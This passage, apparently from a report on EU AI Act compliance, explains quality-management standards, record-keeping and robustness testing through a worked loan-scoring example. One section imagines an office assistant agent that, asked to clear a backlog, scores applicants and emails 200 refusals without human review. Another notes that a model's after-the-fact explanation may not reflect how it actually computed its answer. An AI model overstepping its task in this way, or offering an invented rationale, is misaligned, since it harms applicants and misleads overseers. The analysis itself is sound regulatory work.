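ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and the organisation sets criteria for how much risk it will accept based on its objectives. The draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that reproduces the draft's definitions. Severity depends partly on how many people the harm affects, whether it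 can be remedied, and whether it affects children or others at particular risk.

Suppose the loan model wrongly refuses 50 reliable applicants a month and the bank would have earned €300 from each. The errors cost the bank €180,000 a year. Better data would prevent them but would cost €250,000 a year, so a manager who considers only the bank's finances would accept the errors and save €70,000. Now suppose that most of these applicants have recently moved from abroad and have no local credit history. The 600 wrong refusals a year then form a pattern that may amount to discrimination, and the bank's saving does not reduce that risk.

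The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 covers individuals and groups, including those 600 people, and a competent one would probably find the problem. The managers must then consider the result, but the standard leaves them considerable freedom to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation leave out a control from its list if it justifies the omission. Adam Leon Smith explains that a harmonised standard cannot leave such choices to the provider, and gives selection from this list as an example. If companies could choose their own obligations, a presumption of conformity would mean little.

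ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and the draft of EN 18286 differ in the same way in how they define "quality". In ISO 9001, quality includes what customers expect. The software company's customer is the bank, which may be satisfied with a model that treats some applicants badly. The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, which protects applicants as far as the law does but doesn't otherwise take their expectations into account.

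### Article 17 and EN 18286

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system and lists thirteen things it must contain. They include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design and testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after release, incident reporting, communication with authorities and others, and record-keeping. The last item is "an accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for the other twelve.

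That framework meets only part of Bovens's definition of accountability. It identifies the actors but no forum, and it gives nobody a right to question them. It is still useful because an authority that wants to question the company about its four-point tolerance can find out whom to contact.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the draft of October 2025, turns Article 17 into more specific instructions. The committee revised the text before publishing the final standard, so some wording may have changed. Under the draft, top management must assign responsibility for the quality system and for reporting on how well it works. The provider must define who has decision-making authority over each AI system, and one specific role must oversee risk management and the approval of risk controls. A company may outsource the work but remains responsible for the result.

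An examiner could use the draft's steps to trace the tolerance from the law to a person:

1. The company identifies the legal requirement, in this case an appropriate level of robustness.
2. It translates this into an unambiguous requirement for the system, for example that income errors of up to 10% may cost at most four points of accuracy.
3. It writes a test plan with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the result.
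4. It runs the test and keeps written evidence of the result, here a loss of three points.
5. The person in the designated role approves the measures that control the remaining risk.

At each step the examiner can ask for a document, and a missing one would be a clear failure. This is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 because the work must produce requirements for a particular product. If the company has no harmonised standard for robustness to follow, it must also show with objective evidence that its own method meets the law.

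The draft is weaker in other places. It has no separate clause requiring internal audits, though it lists audit results among the things a management review should consider. It also makes a confidential channel for staff concerns optional, so the data scientist who thinks four points is too many may have no safe way to say so.

AESIA's *Quality management system guideline*, written for companies in the Spanish agency's testing programme, suggests assigning the compliance strategy to someone with a legal background, testing to a quality assurance or security testing team, incident procedures to a quality manager, and staffing and other resources to human resources. It suggests the chief data officer or the owner of the AI system for risk management. The guideline expects providers to document these assignments in job descriptions, where appropriate, and an examiner can compare those descriptions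 with what people do.

Giving risk management to the system's owner seems unwise, at least without a second person to check. The owner usually wants the system released, and so has a reason to find its risks acceptable. The summary table of roles also covers less communication than Article 17 of the law, which mentions customers and other interested parties. The table covers only communication with the national authorities, which it assigns to the data protection officer or the legal department. It gives nobody the job of hearing from refused applicants.

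In *The state of AI* (2025), a worldwide survey of 1,491 people by the consultancy McKinsey, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said the chief executive oversaw AI governance, and 17% said the board did. On average, respondents reported that two leaders were in charge. Shared oversight can bring in more expertise, but each leader may assume that the other has checked. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show whether any of those leaders had ever stopped a release.

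A bank or other financial institution that builds its own model satisfies most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. It must still meet the article's own requirements for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. An examiner looking for a bank's accountability framework should therefore start with its banking governance documents, which may contain little about AI.

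### A refused applicant and three firms

Now suppose that the software company built its model on a general-purpose AI system, one that can do many different tasks, licensed from a large developer. The company adapted the system to read applicants' bank statements and score their loan applications, then sold the result to the bank. The system misreads the abbreviation for a carer's allowance and leaves out that income, so the bank refuses a loan to a woman who could have repaid it.

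Under Article 25 of the AI Act, whoever changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider and takes on the provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about a firm that turns a general-purpose system into a recruiting tool, and notes that the firm becomes the provider because of the change of purpose, not any technical change.

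The company could also take on separate duties as the provider of a new general-purpose model if it modifies the original heavily enough. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes a threshold for the computing power used in the modification, set at one-third of what went into the original model. Adapting a large model to read bank statements would normally take far less, so the original developer keeps its duties for the model while the company answers for the loan system.

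| Firm | Role for the loan system | Answers to | What the applicant can demand from it under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supplier | The software company; EU regulators for its general-purpose model | Nothing |
| Software company | Provider | The national market surveillance authority; the bank, under their contract | Nothing |
| Bank | Deployer | The applicant; its supervisor | Notice that it uses the system, and an explanation |

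The applicant can seek answers directly only from the bank. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the bank must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to help decide her application. It must also assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the system. Under Article 86, if she asks, the bank must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

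The bank might truthfully tell her that the system scored her application and that her income was too low. She could point out that her allowance was missing. To find out why, the bank would have to ask the company, which might have to ask the developer. Her explanation would be limited to what each firm knows and passes on.

The July 2026 amendment to Article 25 improves the first step of this exchange by requiring a developer in this position to give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. If the developer knew that its system misread abbreviations, it should have told the company. But the paragraph that sets these duties exempts a developer that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave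 the company without this help and unable to give the applicant the real reason.

The company can also get the information through the written agreement that Article 25 requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. An examiner should ask for it early, because a company without one has probably built its loan system on something it cannot explain.

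The draft of EN 18286 also requires the company to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor them, and keep what they supply under the control of its own quality system. A small company that licenses a system from a much larger developer may not have that much control. It can test the system and stop using it, but it has little power to make the developer change it.

Responsibility can also move to the bank, which becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A modification is substantial if the supplier did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a personnel department that adjusts scoring weights and lowers a cut-off through the supplier's own settings. The system may then carry different risks even though nobody has changed its code or training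 data. Whether this makes the user a provider depends partly on what the supplier foresaw, so a supplier can affect who answers for later changes by writing its first assessment broadly or narrowly.

If the company failed to test the system properly, the authority can order it to correct the problem, or can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the Act's general penalties. The applicant receives none of that money. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation, but it does not oblige the bank to reconsider her application.

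### An agent that acts through several firms

The three firms know they are making a credit-scoring system. But an AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions with limited supervision, can create such a system without anyone deciding to have one.

Suppose the bank licenses a general office assistant for all its staff, and an employee tells it to clear a backlog of loan enquiries. The assistant gets credit scores through a credit bureau's service, checks incomes through another firm's, ranks the applicants and emails the lowest 200 to say they do not qualify. In effect it has assessed their creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. But the developer sold a general office assistant, the two services only answered requests, and the employee only asked for the backlog to be cleared.

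Article 25 assigns the provider's duties to whoever modifies the system's intended purpose. Schnurr considers this rule poorly suited to agents whose effective purpose emerges from their behaviour instead of from a deliberate choice to deploy them. If such an agent ends up scoring people's credit, there may be no conformity assessment, declared accuracy or quality management system covering what it did, because nobody saw themselves as the provider of a credit-scoring system.

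The bank is the most sensible party to hold accountable for the refusals, because it gave the agent access to credit data and permission to write to applicants, and could have withheld either. An examiner could ask who approved those permissions and whether anyone considered that the agent might use them to refuse loans. But the law should not extend this responsibility too far. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many organisations into providers when they only use a general assistant to summarise CVs or draft exam questions. Permission to send decisions to people seems a better test than access to their files.

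Chains of services can cause a different problem even when each service works as intended. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and others use its score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The risk system's supplier recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The other systems then receive scores outside the range their makers validated them for, and may perform worse even though they haven't changed.

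The same could happen with loans. If the bureau improved its method and everyone's score fell by 20 points, while the agent still refused people below 600, anyone who used to score between 600 and 619 would now be refused. If 4% of the bank's 10,000 monthly applicants were in that range, the bank would refuse 400 more people a month. The bureau can show that its scores are more accurate, and the agent's developer can show that it changed nothing. The draft of EN 18286 requires a provider's monitoring to take account of interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but here the firms may disagree about who the provider is.

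### Whether the people affected have a forum

Critics can fairly object that these standards make staff answer to managers but give the people affected nothing comparable. Much of the evidence is in the draft of EN 18286. When a provider finds that a system does not conform, the draft requires it to inform authorities, certification bodies, importers, distributors, representatives and deployers, but does not list refused applicants. The provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, but the annex on how to do so is only informative, so a company can ignore it and still conform.

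The draft does require monitoring to draw on feedback from affected people, among others, and instructions for use must describe, where applicable, how deployers will let them contribute. An examiner could ask to see that feedback. But giving feedback is much weaker than being able to question someone who has to reply, and the provider decides what to do with the feedback.

Defenders of the standards can reply that a quality management standard does not have to provide justice by itself. Other laws give people rights, and standards make sure a company has the records and named staff to answer when someone uses them. Recital 170 of the AI Act reflects this view. It states that people already have remedies under EU and national law, and that the Act adds a right to complain. For example, a court that orders a bank to explain a refusal will get a better answer if someone has kept the test results.

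This reply is strong in the case of loans. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of how the check had actually used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a court or authority, a forum in Bovens's full sense, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

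An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argued before the Act's adoption that Article 86 could be useful even if data protection law already gave a right to an explanation. One difference is that the data protection right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, though the Court has read this broadly. Article 86 also covers decisions that a loan officer makes on the basis of a model's score.

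The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further than either. A consumer whose creditworthiness a lender assesses automatically can ask for human intervention, give her own view and request a review of the decision, which is what the woman with the carer's allowance needs. Because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, borrowers may rely mostly on the directive. No equivalent directive covers people refused a job by a similar system.

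Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision on their own case. Compensation is also uncertain. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software sold after 9 December 2026, cover injury, damaged property and lost data. They do not cover a refused loan, so an applicant seeking compensation for one would have to rely on national law, data protection law or discrimination law.

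*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But even a good explanation covers only one person's case. The newcomers whom the model wrongly refuses could each receive a truthful letter saying that they had no local credit history, and none of them could tell from it that the refusals formed a pattern. Finding the pattern requires the records of all the applicants, which the bank holds. An authority can demand those records, but a single applicant cannot make it do so.

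## Records that let a decision be traced

The woman whose carer's allowance the loan system missed may not question her refusal for months. By then the bank may have changed its cut-off and the software company may have retrained its model, so any explanation depends on what the firms recorded at the time of the decision.

Logs and technical documentation let a decision be traced. A log is a series of entries that a system writes as it runs, each recording an event such as a score or a loan officer's decision. Technical documentation describes the system itself, including its design, training data and tests.

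### One entry for one refusal

Suppose the bank refused her on 14 March 2028, after the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply. The table shows a log entry that would let an examiner reconstruct the decision, and what information would be lost if a field were missing. The hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code.

| Field | Sample value | What nobody could establish without it |
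|---|---|---|
| Application reference | A-20417 | Whose application this was |
| Time of score | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07, UTC+1 | Which policies applied, and whether the score came before the officer's decision |
| Model versions | Statement reader of 15 February 2028; scoring model 3.2.1 | Which models to test, and whether the company had assessed them |
| Data version | Credit bureau file of 13 March 2028 | Whether the bureau later corrected the data |
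| Original input | Reference to her stored bank statement, with its hash | Whether the system read the statement correctly |
| Values read from it | Income €1,450 a month; debt payments €310 | Whether the mistake lay in the reading or in the scoring |
| Output | 24% estimated chance of default | How far she was from approval |
| Cut-off in force | Refuse above 20% | Why a score of 24% led to a refusal |
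| Human action | Officer 117 confirmed at 10:49:30; reason "income too low" | Whether anyone reviewed the case, and who |

These records let the examiner find the mistake quickly. She opens the statement, adds up the income and gets €1,930, which includes a €480 allowance that the system left out. If she reruns version 3.2.1 with the correct income and gets 16%, the missing allowance changed the result.

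If the company had kept only the values read from the statement, the entry would look correct, since the model properly scored an income of €1,450. With only the statement, the examiner would see the allowance but could not tell whether the system had missed it or given it little weight. The cut-off also matters, because if the bank had lowered it from 25% to 20% on 1 March, the same score would have got her the loan in February.

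### What the AI Act requires

The Act requires much less than this table lists. According to *Article 12*, the European Commission's online copy of the record-keeping rule, a high-risk system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to one of three purposes, which do not include answering an applicant: spotting risks or substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after release, and the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

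Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for credit scoring, so a credit scoring company that logged faults and daily averages could argue that it had complied.

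Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires. If the loan system runs on the bank's own servers, the software company may have no logs to keep.

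Six months is a short time to keep records of a loan decision. If no other rule applied and the bank kept only the minimum, it could delete the entry in mid-September 2028, and an applicant who discovered the missing allowance in October would be too late to use it. The bank would also lose the entries for approved loans long before most defaults occurred. There is a good argument that six months does not suit the purpose of credit scoring, but the Act leaves the firms to judge that first.

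Providers must keep technical documentation much longer, for ten years after placing the system on the market. Under Article 11, they must write it before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires it to cover the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and labelling of the training data, the measures for human oversight, and the changes made during the system's life. Small firms can provide this information in simplified form. The 2026 amendment, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows simplified documentation for firms that have just outgrown the small-business category.

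An examiner in 2031 might therefore find full records of how the company built version 3.2.1 but none of what that version did with application A-20417.

### What the draft logging standards add

Two standards are meant to make Article 12 more specific. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. The European draft includes at least some of the international standard in its own requirements, so a company that follows the draft must also follow those parts, though it can follow the international standard alone.

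Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was finished by the summer of 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June. The enquiry on prEN 18229-1 was due to close on 27 July, according to *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), a project page from ISS, Serbia's standards body. iTeh Standards gives planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for EN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave the Commission about six months to assess and cite them before the duties apply.

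The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025 describes a log entry in general terms. An entry can have a timestamp, a source identifier showing which component or person produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself, and a severity level. Event types include an "inference event", when a model produces a result, and a "user override event". The loan decision would produce several such entries, which the table above combines into one.

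The draft groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes
- **Automated monitoring:** signs of attack, unwanted bias, drift, or inputs from outside the domain of use
- **Human oversight:** interventions by people

The missed allowance would trigger few of these, because the software did not crash and €1,450 is an ordinary income. Only the request and its outcome would leave a record, and even those might not, because under the draft the provider chooses which events to log according to risk. A company that saw crashes and attacks as the main risk might log nothing about this refusal. It would still have to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, where an examiner could challenge them.

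The required contents also focus on malfunctions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, recovery steps, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. This list is good for an engineer repairing a fault, but it omits the cut-off, which is needed to explain a refusal by a system that worked as designed.

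*AI system logging*, an early proposal on the comment site of BSI, the British standards body, called for machine-readable log formats after auditors reported trouble tracing machine-learning models. But the 2025 draft offers an example format only in an informative (non-binding) annex, so two firms can follow the standard and still produce logs that an examiner has to match by hand.

The European draft is stricter about purpose and retention. In the text on iTeh Standards' website, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose, so it is hard to leave the model version out of the logs. But this check covers the system as a whole, so a system can pass it even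 when the decision to refuse a particular applicant remains unexplained.

Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A family that loses a house because the bank wrongly refused a mortgage cannot usually get that house back, so a provider of mortgage software would find six months hard to defend. (The draft's page headers give its number as 18226-1, so anyone citing it should check the title.)

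### Decisions that nobody can replay

Even with a complete entry, the examiner may not be able to repeat the decision. If the scoring model is a regression or a set of decision trees, it should give the same score each time. But the statement reader is built on a general-purpose model, and such models often choose their words partly at random.

Switching off the random choice does not always make a model repeat its answer, because computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server may group its sums differently depending on how many requests it is processing, and the tiny differences that result can occasionally change the model's answer.

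If the reader finds the carer's allowance in October, that does not prove it did so in March. The company has to record the output when it occurs rather than recalculate it later. Repeated runs are still useful. If the reader misses the allowance in 30 of 100 runs, that failure rate is enough to explain the error in March.

Repeated runs also require the old model. The developer hosts the statement reader on its own servers and can replace it at any time. Developers often let customers call a model by a general name that points to the newest version. If the log records only that name, the bank can't tell from it which version it used before an update. Recording a dated version is better, but the bank still has to trust that the developer changed nothing under that label. The developer may also have retired the February version by October. The software company could sensibly use the supply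 agreement that Article 25 requires to demand notice of changes and a period during which old versions remain available.

### One decision in several logs

A decision is harder to reconstruct when an AI agent is involved, because no single firm sees the whole process. The office assistant, for example, gets scores from a credit bureau, checks incomes through another service and emails 200 refusals. The assistant's developer may have a record of its steps, the two services have the requests they received and the replies they sent, and the bank has the emails. Each firm may delete its records on a different date.

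Mismatched clocks can also put records in the wrong order. Suppose the bureau sends a score at 10:15:01 and the assistant emails a refusal at 10:15:02, but the bureau's clock is three seconds fast. The combined logs will show the score being sent at 10:15:04, two seconds after the refusal, so the assistant will appear to have refused the applicant without waiting for the score.

A shared reference number in every request would solve most of this. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires logging functions to make related entries traceable to one another, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. It says entries "should" have timestamps, which makes them a recommendation, although VDE includes timestamps among the things that logs must capture. For decisions about people, traceable links between entries and timestamps ought to be unconditional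 requirements.

### Altered logs

Someone at the bank could also change the log. A hash chain makes this easier to detect by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose an employee rewrites the officer's reason in entry 4,217 of the 10,000 in the bank's March log. The new text doesn't match the stored hash, so an examiner who recalculates the chain can find the first mismatch at that entry.

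An employee who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating the 5,784 hashes from entry 4,217 to the end, which takes a computer less than a second. The bank can make such a change detectable by sending the latest hash to an outsider every evening, because the rewritten chain will end in a different hash from the one the outsider holds.

The chain cannot stop the change or restore the original text, and it cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. For example, if the officer confirmed the refusal without opening the file, the chain will preserve her confirmation like any other entry.

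The draft requires an organisation to identify what protection its logs need, but it lists integrity checks only among the things that logging "can include". EU rules on digital resilience in finance also require the bank to specify in its logging procedures which events it logs, how long it keeps the logs and how it secures them (Springlex, *Article 12 Logging*, 2024).

### Full records and privacy

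The storage required hardly justifies keeping poor loan records. At 10,000 applications a month, six months of entries at 5 kilobytes each take up 300 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Privacy is a much better reason to limit what the records contain. The woman's bank statement may show medical bills and donations to a church, and the allowance may reveal that someone close to her needs care. EU data protection law requires the bank to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it.

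Replacing the data with hashes gives little protection when there are few possible values. There are only 200,001 whole-euro incomes from zero to €200,000, so anyone can hash them all and find the one that matches the recorded hash. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

It is better to keep the statement in a separate, restricted store and put only a reference and a keyed hash in the log. The bank can then delete the statement without breaking the hash chain. But nobody can then check whether the system read the statement correctly, so the bank still has to decide how long a refused applicant should have to complain.

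Removing personal details from logs can also hide discrimination. The bank can't check whether the model wrongly refuses people who have recently moved from abroad unless it knows which applicants they are. The European Union's 2026 amendment eases part of this problem by extending the legal basis for using especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to deployers of high-risk systems. They may use such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

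Staff also have a privacy interest, since the entry identifies officer 117. In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank's customer could learn when and why its employees had consulted his data, but not normally which employees. The log can therefore contain a name that the bank's supervisor may need, even if the applicant may never see it.

### What happened and why

A log entry records that an income of €1,450 went in and a risk of 24% came out, but not which facts drove the score. To find out, the examiner has to change one input at a time and rerun the model, as she did with the missing allowance, so she needs the archived model as well as the log.

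The model gives income so much weight because of the old loans the company trained it on and the choices its engineers made. Annex IV requires the company to document both, but a description of the training data seldom explains a single score. Even the developer of the statement reader may be unable to explain why it missed the abbreviation. If asked, the statement reader could generate a plausible reason, but that text would be a new output and might not describe the original calculation.

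The officer's typed reason, "Income too low", has a similar weakness because it may only repeat what the screen showed her. According to the log, her confirmation came about seven minutes after the score. That is long enough to read a bank statement carefully, but she may have spent the time on something else, such as a phone call.

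## Measuring robustness to ordinary disturbances

In the example of the missed carer's allowance, the mistake was discovered only after the bank had refused a loan. Robustness testing is meant to find such weaknesses before release. Testers take cases with known correct answers, introduce changes that could occur in ordinary use, such as typing errors, missing fields or unusual wording, and measure how much worse the system performs. Testing for deliberate attacks requires different methods because attackers, unlike ordinary users, search for the most damaging change.

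### What the tester has to specify

Nobody can test a system "under any circumstances", as the ISO/IEC definition of robustness would require. Tamponi and colleagues start with a more modest idea, that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output, but find that it is still not specific enough to test. A tester has to know which changes count as small, which outputs matter and how stable they must be. They therefore divide the problem into "robustness of what", the performance that should stay stable, and "robustness to what", the disturbances the system should withstand.

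The choice of performance measure can decide whether a model counts as robust. Suppose applicants understate their income, and the loan model refuses 50 more people who would have repaid and 50 more who would have defaulted. The 50 new mistakes and the 50 new correct refusals cancel out, so accuracy doesn't change. A company that measures only accuracy would call the model perfectly robust, although it now wrongly refuses more people. Tamponi and colleagues want developers to choose the measure according to how much harm each kind of error does. A video filter for children should let very little harmful material through, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. The operator of a system that detects shoplifters may accept false alerts to catch most thieves.

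The relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model. People type loan applications, so the relevant errors are wrong digits and swapped fields, not blurred images. A decision tree that splits applicants at an income of €1,500 may produce very different outputs for €1,499 and €1,501, while a regression would produce nearly the same output for both.

The tester also needs to know the domain of use. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, the robustness standard for statistical methods, separates in-domain from out-of-distribution robustness (ISO, 2025). In-domain robustness covers unusual conditions within the intended use. For a system that recognises German as people speak it in Germany, these include background noise, a poor microphone and rare words. Out-of-distribution robustness covers inputs from outside the domain, such as Austrian German. A developer can test the system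 on Austrian German so that users know what to expect, without promising that it will work.

Familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions also count as out-of-distribution. Suppose the loan model is right about 92% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones. With equal numbers of each, the mix the company designed it for, its accuracy is 86%. At a bank where 80% of applicants are self-employed, its accuracy falls to 82.4%, even if every form is filled in correctly.

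The company defines the domain, which gives it some control over the result. If it limits the domain to salaried employees, the model's poor performance on self-employed applicants is noted as a result of out-of-distribution use instead of a failure. An examiner should compare the stated domain with the people who apply to the bank.

### The steps in ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO closed the vote on the draft standard on 28 April 2026 and still lists the 16-page text as under development. The draft relies on ISO/IEC 4213 to measure performance on tasks such as classification, and on ISO/IEC 23282 for language processing. According to ISO's list of AI projects, the committee is still drafting ISO/IEC 23282 and a new, broader edition of ISO/IEC 4213.

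The method follows a system from planning to retirement. For the loan model, the main steps would be:

1. Before development, the company describes the disturbances that the model should withstand, with their type, range and intensity, and gives reasons for its choice. They might include income errors of up to 10%, a monthly income in the box for annual income, and an empty field after a credit bureau outage.
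2. It sets a threshold for each disturbance and justifies it. If it sets none at this stage, it must do so during development, after evaluating the model's baseline performance.
3. During development, it describes the data, including normal ranges, expected distributions and missing values. If it discovers new risks, it sets thresholds for those too.
4. Before release, it tests each disturbance separately, where possible, and then in "meaningful combinations".
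5. When it moves the model to other hardware or software, it checks that changes in the arithmetic have not pushed any result past its threshold.
6. In operation, it regularly collects data that represent actual use and repeats the assessment with the same thresholds. The higher the risk, the more often it does this.

If the model keeps learning after release, the company must test each update on both the old and new data distributions. Otherwise the model could improve on recent applicants while getting worse at cases it used to handle well.

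Combinations of disturbances matter because their effects do not simply add up. Suppose income errors alone lower the model's accuracy by two points and an empty bureau field alone lowers it by four. During an outage the model may rely more on the stated income, so the two together lower accuracy by nine points. If every test allows a loss of up to six points, the model passes each single test but fails the combined one. Five disturbances have 26 combinations, and the draft leaves the company to decide which are meaningful. An examiner could check that decision against the bank's records of which faults tend to occur together.

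Like Article 9 of the AI Act, the draft requires the company to set its thresholds before the test, and an examiner can check this from the dates. The fallback in step 2 weakens this requirement a little. It makes sense to look at a model's baseline before deciding how much loss is tolerable, but if the company has already tried disturbed inputs by then, it can pick a limit it knows the model will meet.

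### The main measures

The draft describes its measures in words. As formulas, the main ones are as follows, where n is the number of test cases:

| Measure | Formula | When the system passes |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | D = performance on normal data − performance on disturbed data | D is below the threshold |
| Stability | F = cases whose output changes ÷ n | F is below the threshold |
| Sensitivity | F = cases whose output moves by more than ε ÷ n | F is below the threshold |
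| Probability of violation | p = chance that a randomly drawn disturbance breaks the required property | p is below a critical probability |
| Entropy | H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k | No rule of its own; lower values suggest more robustness |

The same case can pass a test of stability and fail one of sensitivity, or the reverse. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 20%, and the company allows estimates to move by up to three points (ε = 3). If a small income error moves an applicant from 15% to 19%, she still gets her loan, so the decision is stable, but the estimate has moved four points, which is over the limit. If the error moves her from 19.5% to 20.5%, the estimate stays within the limit, but she loses the loan, so the decision is unstable.

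The company needs the ground truth to measure a performance drop, and it may have to wait years to learn which borrowers default. Stability and sensitivity tests only compare two outputs, so the company can run them on new applications immediately. However, these tests can't show whether either output was correct, and a model that refused every applicant would be perfectly stable.

A small probability of failure is hard to establish by random testing. If a tester tries n random disturbances and finds no failure, she can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one disturbance in 10,000 causes a failure, she would need about 30,000 tests with no failures. The draft mentions methods that concentrate the search where failures are more likely. One method, multi-level splitting, breaks the path to a rare failure into stages. If there are four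 stages, the last of which is the failure itself, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before, the probability of failure is one in 10,000. The tester can estimate each stage's probability with far fewer samples than she would need to estimate the failure rate directly.

Two further groups of metrics measure the geometry of a model's outputs and how well the model separates its data. The draft advises using them only to compare models, since they provide no absolute standard for a single model to meet.

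For AI agents, the draft adds reachability, or whether a series of actions can lead to a particular state. For the bank's office assistant, that state might be "has refused an applicant without human review". The draft warns that sampling can miss some of the sequences that lead there, and recommends statistical methods only when the range of possible outputs is small enough to cover. An assistant that writes free text and uses several outside services has far too many possible outputs for that.

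### A five-point drop and a six-point limit

Suppose a new version of the loan model gets 1,800 of 2,000 test cases right, or 90%. The company then empties the credit bureau field in every case and runs the model again. It now gets 1,700 right, or 85%. Of the cases it had right before, 130 are now wrong, and 30 that it had wrong are now right. The drop is:

D = (130 − 30) ÷ 2,000 = 5 percentage points

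Another 2,000 loans would have given a slightly different figure. Because the company used the same loans in both runs, the uncertainty depends on the cases that changed. If b is the number that became wrong and c the number that became right, the standard error is:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n = √(160 − 5) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.62 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 3.8 to 6.2 points.

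If the company has set a limit of six points, the estimated drop is within the limit, but the upper end of the interval is not. The draft compares the "measured performance drop" with the threshold, so the model passes under its rule. An authority that wanted reasonable confidence from the same test that the true drop is below six points would fail the model.

The draft's rule has a serious weakness because it ignores the size of the test. If a model's true drop is seven points and 10% of its answers change between right and wrong, it would have about a 7% chance of passing by luck in a test of 2,000 cases. In a test of 200 cases, the chance would be nearly 30%. A company can therefore improve a bad model's chance of passing by testing it on fewer cases. A stricter rule, under which the upper end of the interval has to pass, would instead give companies a reason to test more. The model with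 the five-point drop would pass under that rule if the company found the same proportions in about 3,000 cases. The stricter rule seems better for high-risk systems, because the company chooses the size of the test and the applicants bear the consequences of mistakes.

The choice of data also affects the interval. The draft allows the company to use pairs of cases that differ only in the disturbance, as here, or two separate datasets, one normal and one disturbed. With separate sets of 2,000 loans, the same accuracies of 90% and 85% would give an interval of about 3.0 to 7.0 percentage points. The tester would also have to rule out other differences between the two sets. Separate datasets are sometimes unavoidable, for example when the company wants to know how the model performs in another country.

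Accuracy also understates how many people the outage affects. The outage corrects 30 decisions, which partly offsets the 130 it makes wrong but doesn't help those 130 applicants. Because the model either approves or refuses, all 160 applicants, or 8% of the 2,000, get a different decision. The model passed on accuracy but would fail a 6% limit on changed decisions.

### Spain's guide and the false police reports

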